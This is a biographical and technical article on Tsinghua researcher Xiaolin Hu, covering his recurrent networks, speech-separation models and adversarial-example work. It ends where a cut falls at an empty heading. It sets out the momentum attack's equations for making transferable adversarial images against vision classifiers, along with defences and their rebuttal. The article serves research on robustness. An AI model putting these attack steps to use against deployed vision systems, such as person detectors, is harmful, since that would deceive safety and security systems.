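# Xiaolin Hu: career and research of a Tsinghua computer scientist

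## Education, posts and honours

Xiaolin Hu (胡晓林) is a professor in the Department of Computer Science and Technology at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He works on artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI, and on computational neuroscience, which uses mathematical models to study how brains process information. Much of his research examines how easily people can deceive computer vision systems, including with clothing that hides its wearer from automatic person detectors. Hu studied automotive engineering before turning to neural networks and has worked at Tsinghua since 2007.

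### Basic concepts

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the strengths of its connections, called weights, adds the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the network's answers are close to the right ones. Deep learning is the use of networks with many layers of units, each layer taking its input from the one before.

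A convolutional network is a neural network for images that applies the same small filters at every position, so a filter that responds to vertical edges does so anywhere in the picture. In a recurrent network, the units feed back into themselves or each other, so the network's state changes over time even if the input stays the same. Connections in animal brains also form loops, which is one reason researchers who take ideas from the brain are interested in recurrent networks.

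An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. In the textbook case, the attacker adds a small change *δ* to an image *x* so that *x* + *δ* looks the same to a person but the network assigns it to a different class. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images Based on 3D Modeling* (2026), which Hu co-wrote with Zhu, Huang and others, credits the discovery of this weakness to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who presented it at a conference in 2014. Early attacks edited image files, so they worked only for someone who could change the model's input.

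A physical adversarial example is a real object in front of a camera, so it does not need that access. Zhu and colleagues mention two well-known cases from other groups: stickers that made a network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and a 3D-printed turtle that a network classified as a rifle. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy on either kind of adversarial example.

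### Education and posts

Hu earned a bachelor's degree in 2001 and a master's in 2004 at Wuhan University of Technology, both in automotive engineering. He completed a PhD in automation and computer-aided engineering at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in 2007. His supervisor was Jun Wang, according to Tsinghua University's *Xiaolin Hu* (2021), and his thesis dealt with recurrent networks that solve optimisation problems. A Chinese staff profile, the IDG/McGovern Institute's *胡晓林* (2019), lists his doctoral department as Mechanical and Automation Engineering.

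In September 2007 Hu came to Tsinghua as a postdoctoral researcher with the computer scientist Bo Zhang, and two years later he joined the faculty. His English profile at the IDG/McGovern brain research institute, *Hu, Xiaolin* (2019), lists him as assistant professor from September 2009 to November 2013 and as associate professor from December 2013. The associate professorship was tenured. The institute's Chinese title for the 2009–2013 post is 助理研究员, literally "assistant researcher", which belongs to the research ladder of Chinese universities rather than the teaching ladder.

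Only a date range is available for Hu's promotion to full professor. In December 2025, the department's English profile, Tsinghua University's *Xiaolin Hu*, still listed Hu as "Associate Professor". By August 2026, the updated version, Tsinghua University's *Xiaolin Hu*, listed Hu as "Professor", and its Chinese counterpart, Tsinghua University's *胡晓林*, used the equivalent title, 教授.

A short department listing, Tsinghua University's *Xiaolin HU*, still gave the old rank in June 2026, as did a Chinese profile on the department's AI site, Tsinghua University's *胡晓林*, in late July. The July profile is poor evidence that the promotion came in August, because its text seems to be out of date. It repeats the December figure of more than 20,000 citations, while the August profiles give more than 30,000. The department's own profile may also have been updated late, in which case Hu was promoted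 somewhat before the title changed online.

### Research groups and teaching

Since 2009 Hu has worked in the Tsinghua Statistical Artificial Intelligence and Learning (TSAIL) group, a machine learning group directed by Bo Zhang and Jun Zhu. Zhang, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, belongs to the older generation of AI researchers in China. He was Hu's postdoctoral host, and the two published together on recurrent convolutional networks in 2015, a model of hearing in 2019, and adversarial robustness in 2024.

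Jun Zhu earned both his degrees at Tsinghua, was a postdoctoral fellow and adjunct faculty member in Carnegie Mellon University's Machine Learning Department, and is now a Bosch AI professor at Tsinghua. His main interest is machine learning methods for scientific and engineering data, according to his biography in a paper whose first author, Xiaopei Zhu, is a postdoctoral fellow who works with him. He is a fellow of the IEEE, the international engineering society, and of the AAAI, the main scholarly association for AI. Hu and Jun Zhu have written together on defences against adversarial examples, on generating pop melodies, and on calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

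Hu's interest in the brain has led to further affiliations. In 2019 he headed a research group as a principal investigator at the IDG/McGovern Institute, one of Tsinghua's centres for brain research. He is also on the faculty of the Tsinghua Laboratory of Brain and Intelligence. Outside the university, he is affiliated with the Chinese Institute for Brain Research in Beijing, which is listed beside his Tsinghua address in the paper by Zhu and colleagues.

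His teaching is closer to computer science. Tsinghua University lists four courses:

- Introduction to Deep Learning, for undergraduates
- Deep Learning, for graduate students
- Neural and Cognitive Computation, also for graduate students
- Deep Learning and Financial Data Analysis

The levels of the first three courses come from Hu's Chinese profile at the brain laboratory, Tsinghua University's *胡晓林*, which does not cover the finance course.

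### Editorial roles and honours

Hu has served as an associate editor of four journals. Associate editors find reviewers for submitted papers and recommend whether to publish them. The biography in Zhu and colleagues lists three of these posts as current: *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* (TPAMI), a leading journal of computer vision and machine learning; *IEEE Transactions on Image Processing* (TIP); and *Cognitive Neurodynamics*, a neuroscience journal. The fourth post, at *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* (TNNLS), had already ended.

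That biography still lists Hu as an associate professor, the position he held before his promotion. The paper came out in the October 2025 issue of TPAMI, according to *Xiaolin Hu 0001*, his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp. Any of the three posts may have ended since then, and the one at TIP is the least certain. Hu has been a Senior Member of the IEEE, one grade below fellow, since 2013.

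Tsinghua University credits Hu with four honours, three for research and one for teaching.

| Year | Honour | Class | Hu's rank | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Ministry of Education natural science prize | First | Third | Neurodynamic optimisation models and their applications |
| 2019 | Wu Wenjun AI natural science prize | Second | First | Theory and methods of brain-inspired computational models |
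| 2020 | Tsinghua young teachers' teaching competition, engineering group | First | None given | Teaching |
| 2021 | Wu Wenjun AI natural science prize | First | Third | Theory and methods of robust and efficient deep learning |

Chinese science prizes of this kind go to a team for a body of work, and the award lists the team's members in order. "Third" means that Hu was listed third on a winning team, and is separate from the class of the prize. The 2019 prize is of a lower class than the other two research prizes, but it is the only one for which Hu was listed first. The Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence gives the Wu Wenjun prizes, which are named after a Chinese mathematician known for work on proving theorems by machine.

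The subjects of the three research prizes roughly show how Hu's interests changed. The first was "neurodynamic optimisation", which means solving an optimisation problem with a recurrent network whose state settles at the solution. It continued Hu's doctoral research. The 2019 prize was for brain-inspired models, and the 2021 prize was for work on robustness and efficiency.

### Stated research aims

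On the department's website, Hu names two major interests, the first of which is "adversarial attack and defense of deep learning models". His group makes adversarial examples both as digital files and as physical objects. Hu explains that in doing so "we expose the vulnerability and risk of deep learning models." The group also looks for models that are harder to fool.

Hu's second interest is brain-inspired models. He wants to develop new kinds of network that avoid the limits of current deep learning, which, according to Tsinghua University, he considers to include vulnerability to adversarial examples. The two interests are connected because Hu hopes that a network organised more like the brain will, among other things, be harder to deceive. Experiments have to test this, since a model can borrow a feature of the brain without becoming more robust. To find out which features are worth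 borrowing, his group simulates functions of animal brains and works with neuroscientists who are mapping the wiring of the mouse brain.

Two recent papers by Hu and colleagues link deep learning and neuroscience. In 2025, Hang Chen, Chufeng Tang, Xiao Li and Hu published a deep learning method for picking out individual neurons in electron microscope images, a necessary step in mapping the connections between them. In 2024, Kai Li, Fenghua Xie and others, with Hu as the last author, published a deep learning model that uses video to help separate the voices of several speakers. They based its design on the loops that connect the cortex, the brain's outer layer, with the thalamus, a relay station deeper inside.

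Hu described his aims differently in 2019. In a statement for the IDG/McGovern Institute, he said he was mainly interested in the overlap between deep learning and neuroscience. He wanted to draw new models from the brain and to use deep learning to find out how the brain processes sensory information. He listed traffic sign detection, face detection, image segmentation (dividing a picture into its parts) and medical image analysis as applications, along with a new project on generating lyrics, melodies and chords. He did not mention adversarial examples, although the first publication listed below the statement was a 2018 paper on defending against them. Attack and defence, then one topic among several, have since become the first of his two declared aims.

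Hu also publishes work outside these two aims. Of the ten recent papers the department lists, four deal with adversarial attacks or defences and three with speech, including the one whose model is based on the cortex and thalamus. The other three are about tracing neurons, calibration, and a tool for cutting objects out of images with a user's guidance. dblp also lists several papers on 3D object detection for road traffic. Many of these papers have a student as first author and Hu as last, the usual place for the head of a group in this field.

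### Papers by other researchers of the same name

Several scientists share Hu's name, which can confuse publication counts. dblp distinguishes them by number. The Tsinghua researcher is "Xiaolin Hu 0001", and "Xiaolin Hu 0002" works at Georgia State University in Atlanta. By early 2026 the entry for 0001 listed 49 journal articles and 92 conference papers, consistent with Hu's own figure of more than 100.

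Even so, the entry probably includes some papers by a different Xiaolin Hu. Since 2023 it has included five conference papers written with Yong Liu, most of them on machine learning theory or adapting language models, and one on search engines that favour AI-written text. None has a co-author from among Hu's regular collaborators at Tsinghua, and their subjects are not close to Hu's stated aims. Automatically compiled citation totals can contain the same mistake, so the affiliation printed on a paper is a better guide to who wrote it than the author's name.

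## Recurrent networks, from optimisation to models of the brain

Hu has worked on recurrent networks since his doctorate. His early networks solve mathematical problems without learning from data. The later ones, whose designs borrow from the anatomy of the brain, learn to recognise objects, read text and separate voices. The borrowed features help some models more than others.

### Networks that solve optimisation problems

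The subject of his thesis, Hu's *Solving variational inequalities and related problems using recurrent neural networks* (2007), is a family of problems that includes much of constrained optimisation. A variational inequality starts from a set *K* of allowed points and a function *F* that assigns a vector to each point. The set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The task is to find a point *x\** in *K* such that

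*F*(*x\**) · (*z* − *x\**) ≥ 0 for every *z* in *K*.

If *F* is the gradient of a cost, the condition means that no small step from *x\** towards another allowed point lowers the cost to first order. If the cost is also convex, *x\** minimises it. The condition also describes problems with no single cost to minimise, such as finding an equilibrium between competitors who each have their own cost.

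A projection network finds such a point by letting its state *x* change over time:

d*x*/d*t* = *λ*(*P*(*x* − *αF*(*x*)) − *x*)

Here *P* returns the nearest allowed point, *α* sets the length of a trial step and *λ* sets the speed. The network takes a trial step against *F*, returns to the allowed set if the step has left it, and moves its state towards the result. The network is recurrent because its state feeds back into its own rate of change.

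The state comes to rest only where *x* = *P*(*x* − *αF*(*x*)). For any point *y*, the nearest point *p* in *K* satisfies (*y* − *p*) · (*z* − *p*) ≤ 0 for every *z* in *K*. Substituting *y* = *x* − *αF*(*x*) and *p* = *x* gives the variational inequality again, so the resting points are exactly the solutions.

Suppose the problem is to minimise (*x* − 3)²/2 with *x* between 0 and 2. The gradient is *F*(*x*) = *x* − 3. With *α* = 1, the trial step always lands on 3, and the nearest allowed point is 2. The equation becomes d*x*/d*t* = *λ*(2 − *x*), so the state settles at 2. If it starts at 0 with *λ* = 1, it reaches about 1.26 after one unit of time and 1.90 after three.

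Convergence is obvious in this example but needs proof in general. The projection network is older than Hu's thesis. Wang, who was Hu's supervisor, and Xia had already extended it to a wider class of problems in *A general projection neural network for solving monotone variational inequalities*. Hu and Wang modified this general version in *A Recurrent Neural Network for Solving a Class of General Variational Inequalities* (2007). They proved that, under suitable conditions, their network reaches a solution from any starting state, and that under other conditions it does so exponentially fast.

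None of this relies on biology. The weights come from the problem, and the evidence that the network works is a proof.

### Recurrent convolutional networks

At Tsinghua, Hu put feedback into networks that learn. In a standard convolutional network, information only moves forward, from one layer to the next. In the visual cortex, neurons also have many connections to others in the same layer. Liang and Hu (2015), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Network for Object Recognition*, added connections of this kind to the convolutional layer. In simplified form, the output of a unit at step *t* is

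*x*(*t*) = *f*(*w*ᶠ · *u* + *w*ʳ · *x*(*t* − 1) + *b*).

The patch *u* comes from the layer below and stays the same while the network processes one image. The patch *x*(*t* − 1) contains the outputs of the unit and its neighbours one step earlier. Training sets the filters *w*ᶠ and *w*ʳ and the constant *b*, and *f* is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

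To train the network, researchers unfold it in time, writing out each step as a separate layer with the same weights. More steps therefore make the network deeper without adding parameters to train. Each step also widens the region of the image that affects a unit. With 3×3 filters, this region is initially 3 pixels wide. Each recurrent step brings in input from neighbouring units, which extends the region by one pixel on each side, so its width grows to 5 pixels after one step, 7 after two and 9 after three.

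Liang and Hu tested the network on four standard sets of small images: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (photographs of objects), MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers). It beat the best models of the time on all four with fewer trainable parameters, and larger versions did even better. These benchmarks are now easy, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

Liang and Hu explain the success in engineering terms. Unfolding makes the network deep without adding parameters, and it creates several paths of different lengths through the network, which can make training easier. Neither reason requires the cortex to work the same way. Liang and Hu drew on the cortex to decide where to put the connections, and the connections proved useful there on benchmarks.

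Context matters more in scene labelling, the task of assigning every pixel to a category such as road or sky, because a patch of blue may be sky or water depending on what surrounds it. In *Convolutional Neural Networks with Intra-Layer Recurrent Connections for Scene Labeling*, also from 2015, Liang, Hu and Bo Zhang used the same recurrent layers so that each unit would take in more context with every step.

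The region can also grow too large. Jianfeng Wang (not Hu's supervisor, Jun Wang) and Hu dealt with this by adding a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the recurrent input:

*x*(*t*) = *f*(*w*ᶠ · *u* + *g*(*t*) × (*w*ʳ · *x*(*t* − 1)) + *b*)

When *g* is close to 0, the unit ignores its neighbours and the region stays small, and when *g* is close to 1, the layer behaves like the original version. In *Gated Recurrent Convolution Neural Network for OCR*, Wang and Hu (2017) combined the gated network with a second recurrent network, which processes the image features as a sequence, to read text in photographs. They reported better results than existing methods on several benchmarks.

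The published NIPS reviews of *Gated Recurrent Convolution Neural Network for OCR* (2017) were favourable but measured. One reviewer called the improvements modest, and another found the gate sensible but not very novel. A third accepted medians for comparing versions of the network, but objected to using the median of the ten best models in the comparison with other groups' methods, and asked for the results of a single model. The evidence that the gate improves on the ungated network is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much the gated network outperforms other groups' methods.

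The second reviewer had suggested trying the gate on tasks other than reading. In *Convolutional Neural Networks with Gated Recurrent Connections*, Wang and Hu (2021) tested it on object recognition and object detection, and again found that the gated version performed much better than the ungated one. To compete with the best models on these tasks, they combined it with other techniques for adapting the region of the image a unit responds to.

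In the later paper, Wang and Hu also give a biological reason for the gate. In the original network, the region each unit responds to grows without limit as the steps continue, whereas a real neuron responds to a limited part of the visual field. The gate makes the model more realistic in that respect, but similar gates were already common in recurrent networks for sequences, and one of the 2017 reviewers compared the gate to them. The improved accuracy does not show that cortical neurons have an equivalent mechanism.

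Another group started much closer to the biology. *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated-recurrent units* (2018) takes differential equations from an existing neural circuit model, with separate terms for excitation and inhibition, and adds learned gates. Hu's networks start with a standard convolutional layer and add one feature of the brain at a time, which makes it easier to test whether the feature helps but reveals less about real circuits.

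### Separating voices

Speech separation means recovering each person's voice from a recording of several people talking at once. The scores below measure how much each model raises the ratio of the wanted voice to all other sound, in decibels (dB). A gain of 3 dB roughly halves the power of the unwanted sound relative to the voice.

*Speech Separation Using an Asynchronous Fully Recurrent Convolutional Neural Network* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a network with five stages of convolutional layers, each handling the sound at a coarser time scale than the one below. Connections run up, down and within stages, as they do in the sensory pathways of mammals. This wiring does not determine the order in which the stages should update. Such networks usually update all their stages at once, but neurons do not all fire together. Hu and colleagues cite recordings from anaesthetised rats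 in which activity spread across one visual area, slowed at the border, entered the next area and then came back.

In the scheme Hu and colleagues prefer, the stages update one by one from the bottom up. Each stage then combines its information with that of its neighbours, and finally all stages send their information to the bottom one. The network repeats this cycle several times with the same weights. They developed the design in steps, testing each on Libri2Mix, a set of noisy mixtures of two voices. They built two versions of every design, one with learned weights on all connections and one with learned weights only on upward connections. They consider the first more biologically plausible.

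| Design | Gain, all connections learned (dB) | Gain, only upward connections learned (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| All stages update at once | 12.6 | 12.1 |
| Stages exchange information between cycles only through the bottom stage | 15.0 | 14.6 |
| The same, without upward shortcuts | 15.1 | 14.6 |
| Final design, with delayed exchange between distant stages | 15.2 | 15.5 |

Most of the improvement, about 2.5 dB, comes from the step in the second row, which was inspired by U-Net, a network for segmenting medical images. The delay in the last row has the clearest biological motivation, since signals take longer to travel between distant brain areas. That step adds 0.9 dB in one version and only 0.1 dB in the other, but the final design also drops some connections, so the delay may not account for the whole gain. The delay also seems to help in a separate test, where adding delayed connections to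 a plain U-Net raised its gain from 11.4 to 13.2 dB, though the benefit was smaller in larger networks.

The comparison between the two columns is also mixed, with the more brain-like version scoring higher in the first three designs but lower in the final one. Hu and colleagues chose the less brain-like version for their later experiments because it was also smaller and faster.

Repeating the cycle 4, 8 and 16 times gave gains of 12.6, 15.5 and 16.7 dB without adding to the model's 6.1 million parameters. At 16 cycles the model beat DualPathRNN, the best earlier model tested on Libri2Mix, by 2.6 dB. On the noise-free WSJ0-2Mix dataset it reached 18.3 dB, below Sepformer's 20.4, but it processed a four-second clip in 1.5 seconds, compared with 5.2 for Sepformer. The tests used mixtures of only two speakers, with no reverberation (room echo).

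Hu and colleagues consider a faithful copy of the auditory system impossible because the timing of neurons depends on too many factors, and they do not claim to have made one. They argue for borrowing from the brain on historical grounds. Studies of the cat visual cortex inspired the Neocognitron, an early layered network that researchers later developed into the convolutional network by adding a better training method. This history supports looking to the brain for ideas, but it also shows that those ideas needed substantial additions from elsewhere.

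The next model adds vision. People follow a voice in a crowd more easily when they can see the speaker's lips, and the thalamus is one of the places where the brain combines sight and sound. *An Audio-Visual Speech Separation Model Inspired by Cortico-Thalamo-Cortical Circuits* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes CTCNet, a network with an auditory part, a visual part and a single "thalamic" layer between them. This layer gathers information from every level of both parts, combines it at the finest time scale and sends it back. After three such cycles, only the auditory part continues.

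Li and colleagues also built alternatives that combine sight and sound elsewhere, and compared them on LRS2-2Mix, a set of two-voice mixtures made from BBC clips.

| Model | Where sight and sound combine | Gain (dB) | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio only | Nowhere | 9.4 | 6.3 |
| CACNet | Top layers only | 9.9 | 7.1 |
| CCNet | Direct links between matching layers | 10.4 | 18.6 |
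| DFTNet (large) | Thalamic layer, with no links between neighbouring layers | 12.9 | 7.6 |
| CTCNet | Thalamic layer | 13.2 | 7.0 |

CTCNet's 2.8 dB lead over CCNet is the best evidence in Hu's work that a specific anatomical idea helped. CTCNet has fewer than half as many parameters, so size does not explain the difference. However, anatomy was also the basis for CCNet and CACNet. CCNet follows known links between the auditory and visual cortex, and CACNet follows higher brain areas that combine the senses. Only the experiment could show which of the three designs suited the task.

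Li and colleagues suggest that information in the top layers may be too coarse to guide the separation, and that CCNet's layers receive less information from other time scales. If so, the important step is combining the senses at a fine time scale with input from every level. An engineer could have tried this without knowing about the thalamus. Li and colleagues also point out that none of the three networks accurately represents the brain, and that CTCNet's success does not mean the other pathways are unimportant for human listeners.

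The largest effect in Li and colleagues' experiments came from training CTCNet's lip-reading network beforehand on a separate set of videos. Without that training, the gain of 13.2 dB became a loss of 2.8 dB because the model overfitted, meaning that it did well on its training examples but failed on new ones.

With more auditory cycles, CTCNet reached 14.3 dB on LRS2-2Mix, 17.4 dB on mixtures from TED talks and 11.9 dB on mixtures from YouTube interviews and other clips. The best competing audio-visual results were 12.8, 13.5 and 9.4 dB, all from AVLIT-8, a model from about the same time whose paper Hu also co-wrote. The methods used different training sets, so the comparison is not strictly fair. When Li and colleagues ran Google's speech recogniser on the separated voices, it got 25% of words wrong, against 85% for the raw mixtures and 18% for the original clean recordings.

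Hu's more recent work on speech is mostly about efficiency. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) present TIGER, a small model that splits sound into frequency bands, with widths based on each band's importance for speech, then processes patterns across the bands and over time in turn. They also made a dataset, EchoSet, by simulating how two voices and background noise would sound in 3D scans of real rooms, accounting for furniture and wall materials. This adds the reverberation missing from the 2021 tests. On EchoSet, TIGER performed about 5% better than TF-GridNet, a leading earlier model, with 94.3% fewer parameters and 95.3% fewer arithmetic operations.

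Xu and colleagues justify this design by its computational efficiency and the properties of speech frequencies, and say little about the brain. TIGER still keeps several features of the older networks, though these are now ordinary engineering tools, whatever their origin: its main blocks share one set of weights, like the steps of an unfolded recurrent network; it combines several time scales; and it uses gates to filter local information.

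### Models of hearing and maps of neurons

Hu has also used networks to explain the brain. In 2019 Qingtian Zhang, Hu, Bo Hong and Bo Zhang published a model of hearing in *PLOS Computational Biology*. The model uses sparse coding, which represents each input as a combination of a few patterns from a larger learned collection. Choosing those patterns is an optimisation problem, because the model has to reproduce the input closely while keeping most of its units inactive. Pooling layers between the sparse coding layers keep only the strongest response in each small group of units.

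The researchers trained the model on recordings of human speech, filtered roughly as the inner ear filters sound. They gave it no labels and did not fit it to any recordings of neurons. They then compared its units with existing measurements from two parts of the auditory pathway. Units in the lower layers resembled neurons in the inferior colliculus, part of the midbrain. Some responded to the start or end of a sound, others to rising or falling frequencies. Units in the upper layers responded to classes of speech sound, such as plosives (*p*, *t*) and nasals (*m*, *n*), as sites in the human auditory cortex do.

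This is a more direct test of a theory about the brain than any of the speech separation results, because it does not depend on accuracy on a task. The researchers also varied how sparse the upper layers were and found that sparser layers distinguished the classes of speech sound more strongly. This suggests that sparseness contributes to the match, but it does not prove that the brain uses sparse coding, because a different mechanism could produce similar responses.

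The 2025 method for identifying neurons in electron microscope images is useful to neuroscience as a tool for mapping the brain rather than as a model of it. Researchers map a piece of brain by following each cell through a long stack of images, so the method has to trace cells accurately. If the software joins two cells by mistake, the map shows connections that do not exist, and if it cuts one cell in two, real connections go missing.

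Better maps of the brain's connections could give Hu's group more circuits to borrow from, but these maps do not show when signals travel along the connections. In the 2021 speech model, the wiring did not determine the order of updates, so Hu and colleagues had to work out an order by hand.

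## The 2017 competition and the search for lasting defences

In 2017 Hu and five Tsinghua colleagues entered a competition on adversarial examples and won all three tracks. Six months later, two outside researchers reduced the accuracy of the team's type of defence to zero, using a kind of attack the competition had ruled out. In later work on defences, Hu's group designs attacks against its own methods before reporting how robust those methods are.

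### The competition

Researchers who invent a defence usually also choose the attacks to test it with, and they may miss the one that would break it. The AI research group Google Brain therefore organised a contest between independent teams for NIPS 2017, a leading machine learning conference. It had three tracks, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*:

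- Non-targeted attack: alter an image so that an unknown classifier gives it any wrong label.
- Targeted attack: alter it so that the classifier gives it one particular wrong label, set by the organisers.
- Defence: classify the altered images correctly.

Teams submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 secret photographs. The labels came from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. No attack could change a pixel value by more than *ε*, on a scale from 0 to 255. The organisers picked *ε* at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 for each batch of 100 images, and gave each program 500 seconds per batch.

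The attackers could neither inspect the defences nor try out images on them, so they had to use black-box attacks, which are made without knowledge of the target model's internal workings. A white-box attacker has that knowledge and can use the model's weights to calculate which changes to an image will most increase the model's error.

An attack earned a point each time it fooled a defence on an image, and a defence earned a point for each altered image it classified correctly. The final scores are the share of possible points each earned.

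| Track | Entries | Tsinghua team (1st) | Second place | Organisers' best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted attack | 91 | 78.2% | 77.7% | 34.6% |
| Targeted attack | 65 | 40.2% | 36.9% | 20.0% |
| Defence | 107 | 95.3% | 92.4% | 77.3% |

The team called itself TSAIL, after the group Hu works in. Its members were Yinpeng Dong, Fangzhou Liao, Ming Liang, Tianyu Pang, Jun Zhu and Hu. Liang had earlier developed the recurrent convolutional network with Hu.

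The defence score is an average, so it hides a weakness in the Tsinghua defence, which classified only 11.8% of images correctly against one of the attacks. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) also make this point in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, the paper behind the baseline defence. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, came 24th. Ranking by average favours defences that stop the attacks most entrants happen to use, but a real attacker needs only one attack that works.

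### The momentum attack

A black-box attacker can make adversarial examples for their own model and hope that they also fool the target. Adversarial examples' ability to fool other models is called transferability. In 2017 the strongest white-box attacks transferred poorly, and Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) tried to fix this in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. Hu was the sixth of seven authors.

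Most attacks use the loss *J*(*x*, *y*), which measures how badly a model does on an image *x* with correct label *y*. The gradient of the loss, ∇*J*, shows which way to change each pixel to increase the loss. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel by the full *ε* in that direction in a single step. This is crude because the gradient may change direction over a step that large. An iterative attack takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient each time. It almost always fools the model it was made for, but it fools fewer other models than the single-step attack does.

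Dong and colleagues kept the small steps but based each one on a running total of the gradients so far:

*g*(*t* + 1) = *μ* *g*(*t*) + ∇*J*(*x*(*t*), *y*) / ‖∇*J*(*x*(*t*), *y*)‖₁

*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) + *α* sign(*g*(*t* + 1))

The total *g* starts at zero. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values, ‖∇*J*‖₁, stops unusually large gradients from dominating the total. The sign function keeps only the direction of change for each pixel. The step size *α* is *ε* divided by the number of steps, so no pixel changes by more than the limit *ε*. The factor *μ* sets how much of the old total to keep. Setting *μ* to 0 gives the ordinary iterative attack, while *μ* = 1, which worked best, counts every past gradient equally.

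Suppose the scaled gradients for one pixel over three steps are 2, 2 and −1. The ordinary attack brightens the pixel twice and then darkens it. With *μ* = 1, the running totals are 2, 4 and 3, so the momentum attack brightens it all three times.

Dong and colleagues explain the benefit in terms of how models divide images into classes. Different models learn similar boundaries around a given image, which is why adversarial examples can transfer between them. But the boundaries differ in detail, and each model has its own small regions of error. An attack that follows only the latest gradient easily ends up in one of these regions and produces an image that fools only that model. In a running total of gradients, recurring directions build up and one-off directions tend to cancel out, so the attack is more likely to move past the region.

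Successive steps of the momentum attack pointed in more similar directions than those of the ordinary attack, which fits this account. Dong and colleagues also mention a simpler possibility, that the attack may transfer better just because steadier steps change the image more in total, even with the same limit on each pixel.

They tested the attack on 1,000 images with *ε* = 16. Images made to fool Inception v3, a Google image classifier, also fooled its successor Inception v4 in 48.8% of cases, compared with 22.8% for the ordinary iterative attack and 28.2% for the one-step attack. Making images for several models at once helped further. The team did this by averaging the models' logits, the raw class scores that a network converts to probabilities. Images made this way for three other models fooled Inception v3 87.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% without momentum.

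Models trained on adversarial examples to resist them, a method called adversarial training, were harder to fool. The momentum attack fooled one such model 40.3% of the time without access to it, about twice the rate of the ordinary iterative attack. Targeted examples did not transfer to other models in the team's tests, so for that track of the competition the team attacked several commonly used models.

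The method is still a standard point of comparison. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) presents a variant that adapts the size of the change to each pixel. The variant had a higher average success rate than the 2017 attack on every model tested.

### The guided denoiser

The team's defence was a denoiser, a network that estimates the adversarial noise in each image and subtracts it before the classifier receives the image. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) found in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* that the obvious way to train such a network, making the cleaned image match the original pixel by pixel, did not work well. Hu was the paper's corresponding author.

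In one test with *ε* = 16, a denoiser trained on pixels removed more than 60% of the pixel error, but the classifier labelled only 13.8% of the cleaned images correctly, compared with 14.4% with no defence.

To find out why, Liao and colleagues measured how far the classifier's responses to the cleaned image differed from its responses to the original at each layer. The difference was small in the early layers and grew in the later ones, until it was almost as large as for the attacked image without cleaning. The difference caused by random noise grew much less. A likely reason is that an attacker chooses noise to match the classifier's weights, so that many tiny changes add up in the same direction. The noise left after cleaning still has some of that structure, so its effects add up again at each layer.

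They therefore trained the denoiser to reduce the error at the top of the classifier:

*L* = ‖*f*(*x̂*) − *f*(*x*)‖

Here *f* is the output of a high layer of the classifier, and the bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. Training changes the denoiser's weights but not the classifier's. In one version *f* is the output of the last convolutional layer, and in another it is the logits. The table shows the accuracy of the logits version on ImageNet photographs, for noise made with the protected classifier and noise made with a different model.

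| Defence | Original images | Same classifier, *ε* = 4 | Same classifier, *ε* = 16 | Different model, *ε* = 4 | Different model, *ε* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Denoiser trained on pixels | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
| Guided denoiser | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |

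The guided denoiser needed only 30,000 original photographs for training, whereas adversarial training used all 1.2 million. It also worked on object categories left out of its training, and it protected a second classifier almost as well as a denoiser trained for that classifier. Its output contained more pixel noise than the adversarial images, and Liao and colleagues concluded that the denoiser partly removes the attacker's noise and partly adds helpful noise of its own. For the competition they combined four classifiers, each with its own denoiser.

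### The rebuttal

In April 2018, Athalye and Carlini published *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, a two-page test of the guided denoiser and one other defence. They used the code and trained models that Liao and colleagues had released. They attacked with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard iterative method, treating the denoiser and the classifier as a single network and calculating gradients through both.

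With *ε* = 4, accuracy fell to 0%, and targeted attacks succeeded every time. Liao and colleagues had reported an accuracy of about 75% for noise of that size.

The two results differ because they concern different attackers. Liao and colleagues called their tests on the protected classifier "white-box", but they made the noise from the classifier alone, as if the attacker did not know about the denoiser. They acknowledged in a footnote that this is properly called an oblivious attack. They also argued that defences against black-box attacks matter more, since attackers seldom have full access to a practical system.

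In earlier work, Carlini had helped to define the oblivious attacker, an extremely weak opponent used to show that some defences fail even against it. Athalye and Carlini write that "security against oblivious attacks is not useful", because any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. In their view, even a black-box attacker should know which defence the target uses and lack only its exact weights. The competition did not test defences against such attackers, because participants had to submit their attack programs without knowing what the defenders had built.

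Athalye and Carlini are right about the white-box claim, which failed against a routine attack. The competition result still holds under the competition's conditions. Kurakin and colleagues, who include Hu and the rest of the Tsinghua team, largely agree. They write that denoising defences fail when the attacker knows about them but can be effective in the black-box case, and they cite the winning entry as an example of such a black-box defence.

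Researchers now expect anyone who proposes a defence to test it with adaptive attacks, which are designed by someone who knows exactly how the defence works. Hu's later papers include such tests. Xiao Li is the first author and Hu the corresponding author of the papers on the three defences described below.

### Recognising objects by their parts

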